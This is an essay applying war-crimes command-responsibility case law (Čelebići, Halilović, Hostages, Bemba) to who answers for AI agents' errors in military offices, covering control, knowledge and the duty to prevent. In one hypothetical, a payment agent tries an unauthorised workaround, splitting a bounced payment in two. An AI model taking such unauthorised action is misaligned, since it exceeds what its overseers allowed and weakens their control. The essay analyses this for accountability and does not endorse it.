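In 1992, Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serb prisoners at the Čelebići camp, where guards killed and tortured some of them. Zdravko Mucić ran the camp, but no document appointed him. His lawyers argued that someone without a formal appointment should count as a superior only if his position was equivalent to a formal one. The ICTY (2001) disagreed. The judges reasoned that armies in such wars often form in a hurry, and that a court requiring a letter of appointment could not hold someone responsible who had a commander's powers but no paperwork. Mucić controlled the guards, arranged transfers and could release prisoners. His own defence had said that discipline was far better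 when he was there. The judges even treated his kindness to some prisoners as evidence of his control over the camp, because he could not have helped them without it.

Zejnil Delalić's position was much closer to staff work. For the camp's first months he was a coordinator between the civilian authorities in the town of Konjic and the military, and he signed many documents, which the ICTY trial judges examined one by one in their 1998 judgment. He had signed an order to reopen a railway line, and a brigadier conceded that his signature helped to get the order carried out faster, but the judges decided that the order would have been valid without it. He had also signed the only three forms in evidence releasing prisoners in June and July 1992, but he had signed each one "for" the head of the investigating body. If he did hold a meeting about which prisoners to release, the judges wrote, it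 could have been "a gratuitous exercise of his enthusiasm to be relevant". He had also suggested Mucić's name for the camp job in an informal conversation, and the judges thought it odd that a man with the power to appoint would need to suggest anyone.

Delalić later took command of a combat formation, and in August 1992 he sent two orders concerning the camp. In the second, he complained that nobody had carried out the first. The judges acquitted him for this period too. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, the judges accepted nearly all of his defence's arguments.

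The prosecutors appealed, arguing that a person with "substantial influence" over the perpetrators should count as a superior. They relied partly on the conviction of Akira Mutō, Yamashita's chief of staff, whom the Tokyo tribunal had found to be in a position to influence policy. The appeal judges found it hard to tell whether that conviction rested on his influence or on his own part in the crimes, and gave it little weight. The prosecutors also cited the case of a manager at the Röchling steelworks in Germany, where forced labourers had suffered abuse. The judges said this man had real power over the workers' conditions, including through his dealings with the Gestapo about the works police. They found no rule of customary law that made influence enough, and upheld Delalić's acquittal.

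The tribunal's trial judges took the same approach that year to Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician. Case Matrix Network, a legal information service, quotes their finding that he had "tremendous influence and power" and sometimes gave orders to soldiers. They still concluded that he lacked effective control, but convicted him on other grounds.

Many headquarters staff are in Delalić's position. A staff officer may recommend an AI agent to a dozen battalions, write the guide to using it and initial its approval form. These steps all affect what the agent does, but under the reasoning in Čelebići, the officer has effective control only if the battalions would have had to stop using the agent if the officer had told them to.

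### An inspection team without command

Sefer Halilović was more senior than Delalić. He was deputy commander of the Bosnian army's supreme staff when its commander, Rasim Delić, sent him to Herzegovina in 1993 to lead an inspection team. Soldiers taking part in operations there killed civilians in the villages of Grabovica and Uzdol. The trial judges acquitted Halilović even though, according to SENSE, a news agency at the tribunal, they found that his function was to "coordinate and control" combat operations.

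According to the ICTY appeal judgment (2007), Halilović's team inspected and coordinated units and reported to Delić, who decided whether to use or replace a unit. Halilović issued orders to carry out Delić's instructions. One commander disobeyed him, and another did not act on an order until Delić had confirmed it. Halilović therefore needed Delić's authority to have his orders obeyed.

The ruling is narrow because the indictment based his control only on the claim that he commanded the operation. On appeal, the prosecutors argued that his rank or his role as team leader could also have given him control, but the judges found that the prosecutors had not clearly made that case at trial. The decision therefore doesn't establish that the head of an inspection team can never have effective control. A team with the power to ground a unit on the spot might well have it.

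The judges also noted that a police officer may be able to prevent and punish crimes throughout a district without being the criminals' superior. A superior must also be senior to the perpetrator in a formal or informal hierarchy. The network security team on a military base can probably disconnect any AI agent there, including the supply sergeant's. Under the Halilović reasoning, the team would not answer for that agent's mistakes, because it has no authority over supply. If the ability to stop an agent were enough, the team would answer for every wrong order, payment and form on the base. An inquiry should therefore establish whether a person had authority over the task as well as the power to stop the software.

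### From commanders' powers to software permissions

Appeal judges have said that there is no definitive list of signs of effective control, and that a court must consider any obstacles the superior would have faced. *Indicators of effective control*, published by the IRMCT, the body that took over the UN tribunals' remaining work, collects the relevant passages. The fullest list has ten items and comes from the International Criminal Court's trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops fought abroad. Appeal judges later acquitted him on other grounds. Buchan and Tsagourias test the list against autonomous cyber weapons and conclude that most of it applies. The table adapts the list to staff work.

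| What judges look for in a commander | Equivalent power over an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Issuing orders | Changing the agent's instructions |
| Making sure that people obey | Reading its logs and confirming that a change has taken effect |
| Controlling weapons and communications equipment | Granting or removing permissions and access to data |
| Controlling finances | Setting a limit on what it can spend |
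| Sending forces in and withdrawing them | Refusing to deploy it, or suspending it during a task |
| Replacing or removing members of the force | Restoring an earlier version or retiring the agent |
| Disciplining people and starting investigations | Reversing its actions, preserving its logs and reporting the fault |

The last row fits least well, because nobody can discipline software. Reversal matters more in an office than it did in any of the war crimes cases, because a clerk can often cancel an order or restore a file, while a commander cannot undo a killing. Someone who could have reversed an agent's error in time had real control over the harm, even if the error itself was unavoidable.

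The same trial judges listed four signs that control is missing, and each has a fairly close equivalent in an office. Another authority may have exclusive power over the forces, as when only the vendor can change an agent's settings. Troops may ignore orders, just as an agent may keep behaving the same way after someone changes its instructions. The chain of command may work badly, for instance because alerts go to the mailbox of someone who has left. Intermediaries may also obstruct control, as when a help desk has to approve every request to suspend an agent.

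In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, wants designers of autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders can understand what a weapon can and cannot do, limit where and for how long it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. The judges took this for granted. An office can easily apply such limits to an agent by confining it to certain accounts or to working hours. It is harder to ensure that staff understand the agent. A clerk who does not know that the agent reads "40" as forty boxes can correct the order but will see no reason to.

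### Dividing control between the three roles

Suppose a finance office uses an AI agent to pay soldiers' travel claims. The company that built and hosts the agent is the developer. The major who runs the office and decided to use the agent is the mission owner. The clerk who watches the list of payments is the operator.

The company can change the model and its connection to the payment system. The major can refuse to use the agent, cap the amount it may pay or require a person to approve each payment. The clerk can pause the agent and ask the bank to cancel a payment. If the agent pays the wrong soldier, all three may have had effective control, since the test does not require sole control. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of a programmer who supplies a cyber weapon's scenarios and a commander who decides when to use the weapon, relying on the programming without question. They think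 both can have effective control. Courts can then apportion responsibility according to how much control each person had at the time.

Spadaro, drawing on the legal scholar Tim McFarland, distinguishes narrow control measures, such as aiming a weapon and pulling its trigger, from much broader ones, such as setting goals and rules of engagement. The clerk's pause button is a narrow measure, and the major's cap on payments is a broad one. An inquiry that starts with whoever was at the screen will reach the clerk first, but the cap probably has more effect on how much money can be wrongly paid out.

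The developer's control depends heavily on access. If the office moves the agent to a closed network that the company cannot reach, the company can no longer stop a payment, though its design choices still influence every one. A US rule that vendors may not disable fielded systems has a similar effect. If the company can instead replace the model overnight without telling anyone, it gains control at the major's expense, because the agent in use may no longer be the one the major tested and approved.

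Powers that need someone else's consent are weaker than they look on an organisation chart. The major may be entitled to ask for a change that only the company can make. This entitlement is close to a power to give orders if the contract obliges the company to make the change within an hour. But if the company can queue the request for its next release, the major has only influence, roughly like Halilović waiting for Delić to confirm an order.

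The distinction between roles matters less when one person holds them all. The supply sergeant who built an agent from a template can rewrite its instructions, cut off its access to the ordering system and switch it off, but cannot alter the underlying model. The captain can order the sergeant to take any of those steps, and so has effective control even without having heard of the agent, because effective control is the ability to act, whether or not the commander knows of a reason to. Blaming the captain on that basis alone would be harsh, which is why command responsibility has a separate test for knowledge.

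### Whether there was time to stop it

A pause button is no use for a payment that has already gone through. Judges in the command cases had no need to measure this in minutes, but an office that runs AI agents could. The rule below is only an illustration and has no legal standing. A person has control over a harmful act if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the act is irreversible

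The time available to stop an agent's mistake starts running when the agent acts. Suppose the travel agent sends money to the wrong account at 9:00, and the payment becomes final at 9:15. An alert reaches the clerk at 9:20. The clerk needs 10 minutes to compare the payment with the claim and 5 more to get it cancelled. That would take until 9:35, 20 minutes too late. A faster clerk would not help, because the alert arrives after the payment is final.

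The major could change the result by holding every payment for 45 minutes, which would leave the clerk ten minutes to spare. If the company sent alerts within a minute, the total would still be 16 minutes, which is one minute too long. Someone who can alter these times before the agent starts work has control over the payment, even if that person is asleep when it goes out.

A clerk may also be too late to stop some of an agent's mistakes but able to stop later ones. If the agent repeats its mistake once a minute from 9:00, a clerk who finishes at 9:35 is too late for the 21 payments sent up to 9:20, but can still cancel the later ones and prevent any more. It would be unfair to hold the clerk to account for the first 21, but if the agent is still sending money to the wrong people at noon, the clerk should have to explain why.

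The times have to be realistic. Detection may take twenty minutes on a Tuesday morning, but an alert sent on a Friday night may wait until Monday. Buchan and Tsagourias warn that highly autonomous cyber weapons may act so fast, and send back so much data, that a commander effectively loses the ability to supervise them. A clerk who receives 300 alerts a day has the same problem, even if each payment is slow. The office could measure its actual response time by planting a few false payments.

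Engineers often call a person who can intervene while a machine works "on the loop". Miller gives the example of the Patriot air defence system, which in automatic mode selects and engages targets unless its operator aborts the launch. Whether such a person has any control depends on the inequality. In staff work, the time available to intervene varies widely. A supply order may be reversible until the truck leaves the depot, and a deleted file may be recoverable until the backup expires, but a personnel record sent to the wrong mailing list becomes irretrievable almost at once. Supervision that is adequate for an order of oil filters would be worthless for that record, so the office would need a person to approve each message before it went out.

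The timing test covers only half of effective control, because a commander who could not prevent a crime may still have been able to punish it. The nearest equivalents to punishment for an agent are recovering the money, finding the fault and suspending the agent until someone has fixed it. The clerk in the first example had no control over the payment at 9:00, but may well have been able to do some of this by lunchtime.

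### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people who work with automated systems can end up in a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When something goes wrong, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

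One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed the valve had closed because an indicator light in the control room had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They took more than two hours to shut a second valve and stop the leak, by which time the reactor core was overheating, and they received much of the blame.

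An effective-control rule would prevent the crudest version of this. If an office names the clerk as the agent's "supervisor" but gives the clerk no way to pause it, the clerk lacks the material ability to prevent anything, which is what the Čelebići judges looked for. Similarly, Spadaro argues that convicting a weapon's operator who had no chance to intervene, or who could not have understood what the system was doing, would come close to punishing someone without fault.

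The rule works less well for the operators at Three Mile Island. They had the material ability to stop the leak all along by closing a valve, as they eventually did, but they lacked a reason to close it sooner. A strict reading of effective control would therefore leave them in the crumple zone, and only the test of what they knew or should have known could clear them of blame. The timing rule does better because it includes the time needed to detect the fault. It would also lead an inquiry to whoever chose an indicator that showed the signal sent to the leaking valve instead of the valve's actual position.

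Organisations can also give someone control that exists only on paper. The finance office could give its clerk a pause button and then report constant human control. If nobody checks how long an alert takes to arrive, the button makes the clerk easier to blame without making the payments safer. The appeal judges in Čelebići held that a court may presume someone with formal authority had effective control unless there is proof to the contrary. That presumption is reasonable for a general with a headquarters, but a clerk would have to rebut it with logs and alert times that belong to the company or the ministry. An armed force that adopts the test should drop the presumption for operators and require whoever assigned the clerk to supervise the agent to show that the clerk had time to stop it.

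If only people with control can be held to account, the major, at the other end of the hierarchy, also has a reason to avoid having control, for example by buying an agent that nobody in the office can suspend. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a commander's duty to control a weapon continues after its launch, but that is little help if the weapon was built so that the commander can't control it after launch. The better answer is that the major had control when buying the agent, because the major could have refused to buy it.

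## Knowledge: what each person knew or should have known

The supply sergeant's captain could have ordered the agent switched off at any time but had never heard of it. Whether this ignorance excuses the captain depends on which standard of knowledge applies. Military courts, UN tribunals and the Rome Statute have used four different standards. An officer who leaves a pile of complaints unopened may escape responsibility under the standard most favourable to the accused, while under the least favourable, an officer can be at fault without having received any complaints.

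### Four standards

Actual knowledge is the hardest to prove. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. Their company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had his headquarters about 150 metres from the village. Prosecutors argued that he knew what his men were doing and could have stopped them by radio. At his court-martial in 1971 the judge told the panel that the law required "actual knowledge plus a wrongful failure to act", and that they could not infer knowledge from his position as commander. The panel acquitted him.

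A statement of the law from the case, which Digital History reproduces, repeats the maxim that a commander is responsible for everything the unit does or does not do. Under that statement, the commander is criminally responsible only if he knowingly takes part in his men's crimes or knowingly fails to intervene. The Army's 1956 field manual was stricter because it also covered a commander who "should have knowledge, through reports received by him or through other means", as Human Rights Watch quotes it. The judge did not apply that wording because the United States normally tries its own soldiers under ordinary military law, and had done so in this case.

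Under the Rome Statute, a civilian superior must have either known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that "clearly indicated" them. Conscious disregard means the superior was aware of the information and ignored it. A director who reads a memo about stolen payments and throws it away meets this standard, but one who never opens the envelope probably does not, unless the director had guessed what was in it.

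The statutes of the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) and Rwanda use the phrase "had reason to know". In the Čelebići appeal, the ICTY held that a superior is liable only if "information was available to him which would have put him on notice". The information can be quite general. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. Information that reached him counts even if he never read it.

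"Should have known" is the Rome Statute's standard for military commanders, with the qualification "owing to the circumstances at the time". It is usually read to mean that a commander who received no warning can still be liable if a careful commander would have found out.

All four standards allow circumstantial proof. Human Rights Watch cites the military lawyer A. P. V. Rogers, who thought a court could infer actual knowledge if crimes were widespread enough to be notorious. But crimes take time to become notorious. The killings at My Lai happened in one place within a few hours, so Medina might not have been convicted even under a "should have known" standard. The supervisors of an agent that makes 300 wrong payments in ten minutes have a similar defence, at least for those ten minutes.

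### Whether a commander must go looking

Courts have disagreed for decades about whether a commander must seek out information or only respond to the information he receives. Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who commanded German forces in the Balkans, told the Hostages tribunal that he had not known of many unlawful killings because he was away from his headquarters. The tribunal answered that a general in charge of occupied territory must require adequate reports and ask for more if they are incomplete. If he fails to, he "is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defense", according to the transcript published by Harvard Law School.

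Prosecutors in the Čelebići case built on this to argue that a superior who lacked information because of a serious neglect of duty should count as having had reason to know. The ICTY appeal judges rejected the argument. They reviewed the post-war cases and found that the courts which spoke of a duty to know had also found that the accused had been warned. List had received reports of the killings. The industrialist Hermann Röchling had inspected his works and could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms. The judges concluded that customary law imposed no general duty to know whose breach would make a superior guilty of subordinates' crimes.

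Trial judges in another case had taken the opposite view, holding that ignorance was no defence for Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, if it resulted from his own negligence. In 2004 the ICTY appeal judges overturned that reading too, and endorsed a warning from the Rwanda tribunal that talk of negligence leads to "confusion of thought". But the drafters of the Rome Statute had already chosen "should have known" for commanders, and in 2009 ICC judges in the Bemba case said that this standard requires commanders to make more active efforts to find out what their troops are doing. The ICTY's "reason to know" standard may be closer to "should have known" than the wording suggests. The Čelebići judges remarked that if "reason to know" includes a duty to inquire further once a commander has some general information, it hardly differs from "should have known" as some post-war courts had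 used it.

In the part of the Čelebići ruling most useful for staff work, the judges said that a commander who does not keep informed, or does not "set up a monitoring system", may be neglecting a duty and face military discipline, even if this is not a crime. They objected to a duty to seek information because it came close to convicting people of atrocities for negligence, but an internal inquiry carries no such risk. An armed force that borrows the knowledge test can therefore expect its officers to seek information without contradicting Čelebići.

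### Logs, dashboards and alerts as reports

The Hostages tribunal had a simpler rule for information that did reach a general. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) quotes the tribunal as saying that a general could not normally "deny knowledge of reports received at his headquarters", because staff send them there for his benefit. General Walter Kuntze, who stood in for List, claimed that he had never heard of Jews and Roma being rounded up in his area. The tribunal held that he knew of it through the reports addressed to him.

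Of the things an AI agent produces, an alert is closest to such a report. If the finance office's travel agent emails the major that the name on a claim does not match the name on the bank account, the major should not be able to plead that the email went unread. A dashboard is a slightly weaker case, because someone has to open it. But its purpose is to let the person in charge see how the agent is doing, and if it shows reversed payments rising from two a week to thirty, that information is available in the Čelebići sense.

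Raw logs are a harder case. Suppose the travel agent handles 400 claims a day and logs 50 lines for each. At two seconds a line, the major would need about eleven hours to read one day's 20,000 lines. If every line counts as a report, the major is treated as knowing everything the agent has ever done, which amounts to strict liability. The Čelebići judges rejected strict liability, but they also said that a superior need not have read the information. They were thinking of documents that a person could read, and applying their statement to raw logs would come close to imposing strict liability.

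An inquiry could instead check whether an ordinary search would have found the fault. If a one-minute search would have listed every mismatch between a claimant's name and an account name, the log is much like a letter the major left unopened. But it would be unfair to say the major had been told if finding the fault would have taken an engineer a week.

Too many alerts can be as useless as an unread log. The Hostages tribunal also expected a commander whose reports were inadequate "on their face" to ask for better ones. A clerk who gets 300 alerts a day, nearly all false, has a plainly inadequate warning system. The major who knows this has notice that the alerts are failing, but not of each wrong payment they flag.

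The tribunal's rule on absence suits software that runs at night. A commander who was away still answers for events that follow from his orders or from a general policy he laid down. He does not ordinarily answer for an emergency that called for a fresh decision, unless he approved of what was done once he heard about it. An agent that pays claims at two in the morning under a major's standing instructions is applying the major's policy. If a payment bounces and the agent tries a workaround that nobody authorised, such as splitting the sum in two, that is closer to a fresh decision. Whether the major answers for it then depends mostly on how the major responds the next day.

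If nobody switched on logging, there may be no information that would have put the major on notice. Under the "had reason to know" standard, this would usually clear the major of a crime. The Čelebići judges made an exception for a superior who had the means to find out and "deliberately refrained from doing so". That exception would cover a major who turned the logs off after an embarrassing audit, but not one who never thought about logs, or a sergeant whose template came with logging off and didn't mention it. In the sergeant's case, the fault more likely lies with whoever designed the template.

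Motive matters less in a disciplinary inquiry. Running an agent that pays out public money without recording what it does is a bad decision whatever the reason, and the person who made it should not benefit from the missing evidence.

### This error or this kind of error

Whether an error was foreseeable depends on how specifically an inquiry describes it. Almost anyone can foresee that an AI model will sometimes make mistakes, but nobody can foresee that an agent will send Sergeant Maria Garcia's travel money to Sergeant Mario Garcia on a particular Friday. An inquiry could therefore blame everyone by describing the error broadly, or clear everyone by describing it narrowly.

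The UN tribunals settled on a standard in between, in rulings collected in IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in Bosnia where guards beat detainees. A beating is torture only if it has a prohibited purpose, such as extracting a confession. The appeal judges held in 2003 that information about beatings does not by itself put a superior on notice of torture. The superior must also have some information, however general, that points to a prohibited purpose.

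A superior can be held responsible for a crime without having thought it likely. Pavle Strugar commanded the Yugoslav forces that shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in December 1991. Trial judges found that he had reason to know beforehand of a real risk that his troops would shell it unlawfully, as they had before, but they thought the law required a strong risk. In 2008 the appeal judges said this was a mistake, because notice of a risk is sufficient if the information is alarming enough to justify further inquiry. In another appeal that year, over crimes by Bosnian army troops, judges held that earlier crimes a superior left unpunished may amount to such a warning, though not automatically.

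By analogy with the Krnojelac ruling, a warning about one kind of fault in the finance office does not count as a warning about every other kind. A workable test is whether a sensible response to the warning would have caught the later error. Suppose the major knows that the agent sometimes pays claims late. A sensible major would check processing times, but that would not reveal money going to the wrong person. If the major knows that the agent has already confused two soldiers called Smith, the sensible response is to check all payments to people who share a surname, which would have caught the Garcia payment.

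The first error of its kind is the hardest case. In a 2022 post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, law professor Chris Jenks describes a crewed system and an AI-enabled one, both under the same commander, that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, Jenks thinks nobody is criminally liable in either case. If the commander knows about the mistakes and sends both systems out again, the commander may be liable for what follows. Jenks suspects that many governments and campaigners are less forgiving of the first mistake when a machine makes it, though he is not sure why.

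For office agents there is at least one good reason, which is that the developer may already have seen an error that is new to the office using the agent. An agent that confuses two Garcias for the first time in one finance office may have made the same kind of error forty-nine times elsewhere in the army, whereas a clerk making that mistake for the first time has no such history.

### Whether opacity is an excuse

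Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to someone who had, or should have obtained, the relevant information. Some lawyers think AI makes this standard unworkable. Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that a commander whose AI-enabled systems carry out various tasks across a mission cannot possibly meet the "should have known" standard. They would judge commanders by what a reasonable peer with proper training would have done. If violations caused by an approved weapon were objectively foreseeable, they would prosecute the officials who reviewed the weapon rather than the commander.

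In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), Zamani argued about autonomous weapons that the standard presumes commanders can understand and foresee what their forces will do, but they often lack the technical knowledge to do this with AI. Even the developers of many advanced systems can't fully explain how they produced a given output.

This confuses knowing how often a system will fail with knowing which cases will fail and why. Suppose tests show that the travel agent sends one payment in 200 to the wrong account. At 400 claims a day, that makes about two wrong payments a day, or ten in a working week. The major cannot know which ten or explain what happened inside the model, but knowing that there will be about ten is enough to decide whether to add a check. Similarly, the Čelebići judges thought that a commander whose soldiers have been drinking had been warned, even though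 he cannot say what they will do. In a proposal that Zamani describes, Jonathan Kwik likewise wants commanders to have enough technical training to understand a system's actual limits, rather than a vague sense that something could go wrong.

The reply goes too far if it treats unreliability alone as notice. Every AI model is unreliable to some degree, so everyone who used one would have notice of everything it might do. The Rwanda tribunal faced a similar problem in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a mayor during the genocide. According to the IRMCT extracts, the appeal judges distinguished between information about the general situation and information that his own subordinates might commit crimes. By the same distinction, a person has notice if they know that a particular agent sends one payment in 200 to the wrong account, but not if they know only that AI models make mistakes.

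Jenks and Roff's argument is therefore more persuasive for weapons than for offices. Jenks describes a weapon that updates its list of targets in flight and may learn the wrong thing from an enemy's tricks. There may be no useful record of how often it fails in those conditions. An office agent that processes the same form hundreds of times a day soon produces enough results for anyone to measure its error rate. But if the company replaces the model, the old rate may not apply to the new version, and a major who knows about the replacement has a reason to ask for a new rate.

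### Whether reviewers notice

Many offices rely on a person to check what an agent produces. When a clerk approves a wrong payment, whether it is fair to say the clerk should have noticed depends on how often people notice such errors.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, sometimes even when other information contradicts it. People make errors of omission, when they miss something because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong prompt. In a 1999 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored simulated flight instruments. Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students without one missed 3 per cent of the same events. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong,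 Will Our Leaders Know* describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated prompts. When the prompts were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less with one another before deciding.

Newer studies are more mixed. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. In May 2025 researchers gave a similar task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken AI and scored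 nearly twice as high on AI knowledge. West Point's teaching about AI may have worked, as the article suggests, but the comparison can't show this because cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, which used a replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions in two experiments. According to the abstract, participants tended to distrust the system's advice, the opposite of automation bias, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the advice reduced this distrust, which is helpful only if the advice is right.

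Approving a travel claim is very different from approving an air strike. The closest match to staff work is an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, reported in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. Like many clerks, they were checking routine paperwork, and the error would have hurt someone else.

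Boredom probably makes this worse. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes how reviewers tune out when they find nothing wrong day after day, and quotes an expert as saying, "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error." A reviewer may therefore pay less attention to an agent's work after it improves from one error in 200 to one in 20,000.

None of these experiments observed military clerks approving payments, so an office that wants to know how well its own review works will have to measure it. It can do so with the false payments it already plants to time its clerk's response. If the clerk catches 12 out of 20, about four of the ten wrong payments each week are getting through. Seeing that result gives the major notice, and a tired clerk's approval is then no longer a reason to believe that the payments are correct. Kahn and colleagues trace automation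 bias to technical design and the organisation as well as to the user, so it would be wrong to blame the clerk alone.

### What each role could have known

The choice of standard matters most when several people each have part of the information. Suppose the company's engineers find the error rate of one in 200 and discover that most of the wrong payments involve soldiers with the same surname. The company emails the major a report with this finding, but the major never opens it. Two soldiers named Garcia then tell the clerk that their travel money is missing. The clerk files both complaints and tells nobody. The next day the agent sends a third Garcia's money to the wrong account. The table shows how a disciplinary inquiry might borrow the four standards and apply them to this case.

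| Standard | Company's engineers (developer) | Major (mission owner) | Clerk (operator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Knew the rate and the pattern, but not that this payment would go wrong | Did not know | Knew that two payments were missing, but perhaps not why |
| Conscious disregard of clear information | Probably not, since the company passed the finding on | No, unless the major guessed what the report said and avoided it | Only if the clerk saw the pattern and ignored it |
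| Had reason to know | Yes | Yes, because the report had arrived | Yes, at the latest after the second complaint |
| Should have known | Yes | Yes, and even if the company had sent nothing, because a careful major would have asked for test results | Yes, possibly after the first complaint |

The engineers know how often the agent fails in general, but they may never hear about the Garcias, especially if the agent runs on a closed network. The clerk knows about the Garcias but doesn't know the agent's error rate. With two complaints from about 2,000 claims that week, the clerk might reasonably guess that one payment in a thousand is wrong. That guess is too low because most of the affected soldiers haven't noticed yet, and the real rate is five in a thousand.

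Nobody had all the information, and an inquiry should not combine what each person knew and attribute the total to one of them. But of the three, only the major could have put the information together, by reading the company's report and telling the clerk to pass complaints on. This is a good reason to apply the Hostages rule on reports to the major and not to the clerk, who may have no right to see the test results. The company's own duties to warn customers about known dangers depend mainly on its contract and on liability law.

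The supply sergeant who built an agent from a template sees every local sign of trouble without relying on a clerk. The company that made the model still has the general failure rates, and the sergeant may not know they exist.

The captain has neither actual knowledge nor conscious disregard, and so is not answerable under either standard. Under "had reason to know", the answer depends on whether there were signs of an agent, such as orders submitted at three in the morning or a two-hour job that now takes five minutes. Under "should have known", the captain may be answerable, because agents are now so common that a careful captain would ask whether the supply section uses one. If the sergeant says no, the captain can reasonably leave it there, but a captain who never asked has a weaker excuse.

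### How a standard can reward ignorance

If only actual knowledge counts, a major who leaves the company's report unopened is safer from liability than one who reads it. A "had reason to know" standard removes that advantage, but it favors a major who never asks for a report that could give him reason to know. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) notes that prosecutors in the Hostages Trial had an easier task because junior officials had often reported the reprisals to the accused. Generals who kept worse records might have been harder to convict.

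A standard that depends on the information people already have will make a careful officer look worse than a careless one. For example, two finance offices might use the same agent. One keeps logs, reviews them every Friday, finds ten wrong payments a week and corrects eight. The other keeps no logs and finds no errors. When a soldier complains to an inspector general, the first office's records show that its major knew about the problem, while the second office can truthfully say that it didn't know.

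"Should have known" reverses this, since a careful major in the second office would have found the same ten payments. But it invites hindsight, because once a payment has gone wrong, the check that would have caught it always looks obvious. Officers who fear being judged this way may demand so many reports that nobody can read them. The Blaškić trial judges held that a commander who had "exercised due diligence in the fulfilment of his duties" and still did not know was not to blame. Their ruling was reversed, but this standard could still serve, at least as policy. An office could apply it by judging the major only on checks that were practical before the error, given the staff and tools available at the time.

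The standard can differ from person to person. Mission owners can demand test results, turn on logging and decide who receives complaints, so "should have known" is a fair standard for them. It should also apply to civilian mission owners, because the Rome Statute's more lenient rule for civilians makes little sense if a civilian director and a major could run the same office with the same agent. Developers can run tests, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for knowing what their own tests found and what ordinary testing would have found. A clerk can do none of these things and should answer only for warnings that the clerk received and had time to read.

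## The duty to prevent, correct and punish

Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a superior who has control over subordinates and knows of their crimes is guilty only if they fail to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to submit the matter to authorities who can investigate and prosecute. A commander who hears that soldiers are about to rob a village and stops them has met this duty.

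A commander's duty depends on the timing. A commander who could have prevented a crime but didn't cannot make up for that failure by punishing the soldiers afterwards. Similarly, a major who recovers a soldier's missing travel money still has to explain why an agent with a known fault was paying claims.

Judges disagree about how much "necessary and reasonable" demands. In the International Criminal Court's main case on the question, they split three to two.

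### The Bemba case

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a party with its own army. In October 2002 his troops crossed into the Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, put down a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003, and some murdered, raped and looted.

In March 2016 the trial judges convicted Bemba as the troops' commander. The verdict was unanimous and the sentence was 18 years, according to International Justice Monitor. Bemba had responded to reports of crimes by setting up inquiries, warning his troops in a speech, holding a court-martial and writing to the UN's representative in the country. The trial judges called these measures grossly inadequate. One inquiry did not question suspects about murder or follow up reports of rape, and only seven soldiers stood trial, for looting minor items and small sums of money. The judges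 thought Bemba mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. They listed six things he could have done, including training and supervising his troops properly, moving them away from civilians and dismissing offenders. He could also have withdrawn them months earlier.

Three of the five appeal judges voted to acquit Bemba in June 2018. They found that some of the crimes were outside the charges. On the rest, the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. Commanders may weigh benefits and drawbacks, and may choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work. The majority warned against hindsight. A court has to identify the specific steps that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in the same circumstances, and can't just compare the crimes with a list of things the commander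 might have done.

The majority also thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" who has to investigate crimes in a foreign country. In its view, an inquiry's failings count against the commander who set it up only if they were serious, he knew of them, it was possible to correct them and he had the authority to do so. The commander's wish to protect his troops' reputation did not make his measures less adequate.

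In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, the two judges would have upheld Bemba's conviction. They pointed out that two of his own missions had worked inside the Central African Republic at the height of the operation, so the border had not stopped him from investigating. In their view, the majority relied on a small fraction of the evidence and overturned findings merely because it had doubts about them. They also noted that the majority criticised the trial judges for not being specific, but never said what Bemba should have done.

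Commentators were divided too. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* also warns that commanders could use distance as an excuse for shirking their duty. An expert quoted in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thought the majority had set the bar "quite low". Karnavas, in *The Reversal of Bemba's Conviction*, defends the acquittal and finds the dissent unpersuasive.

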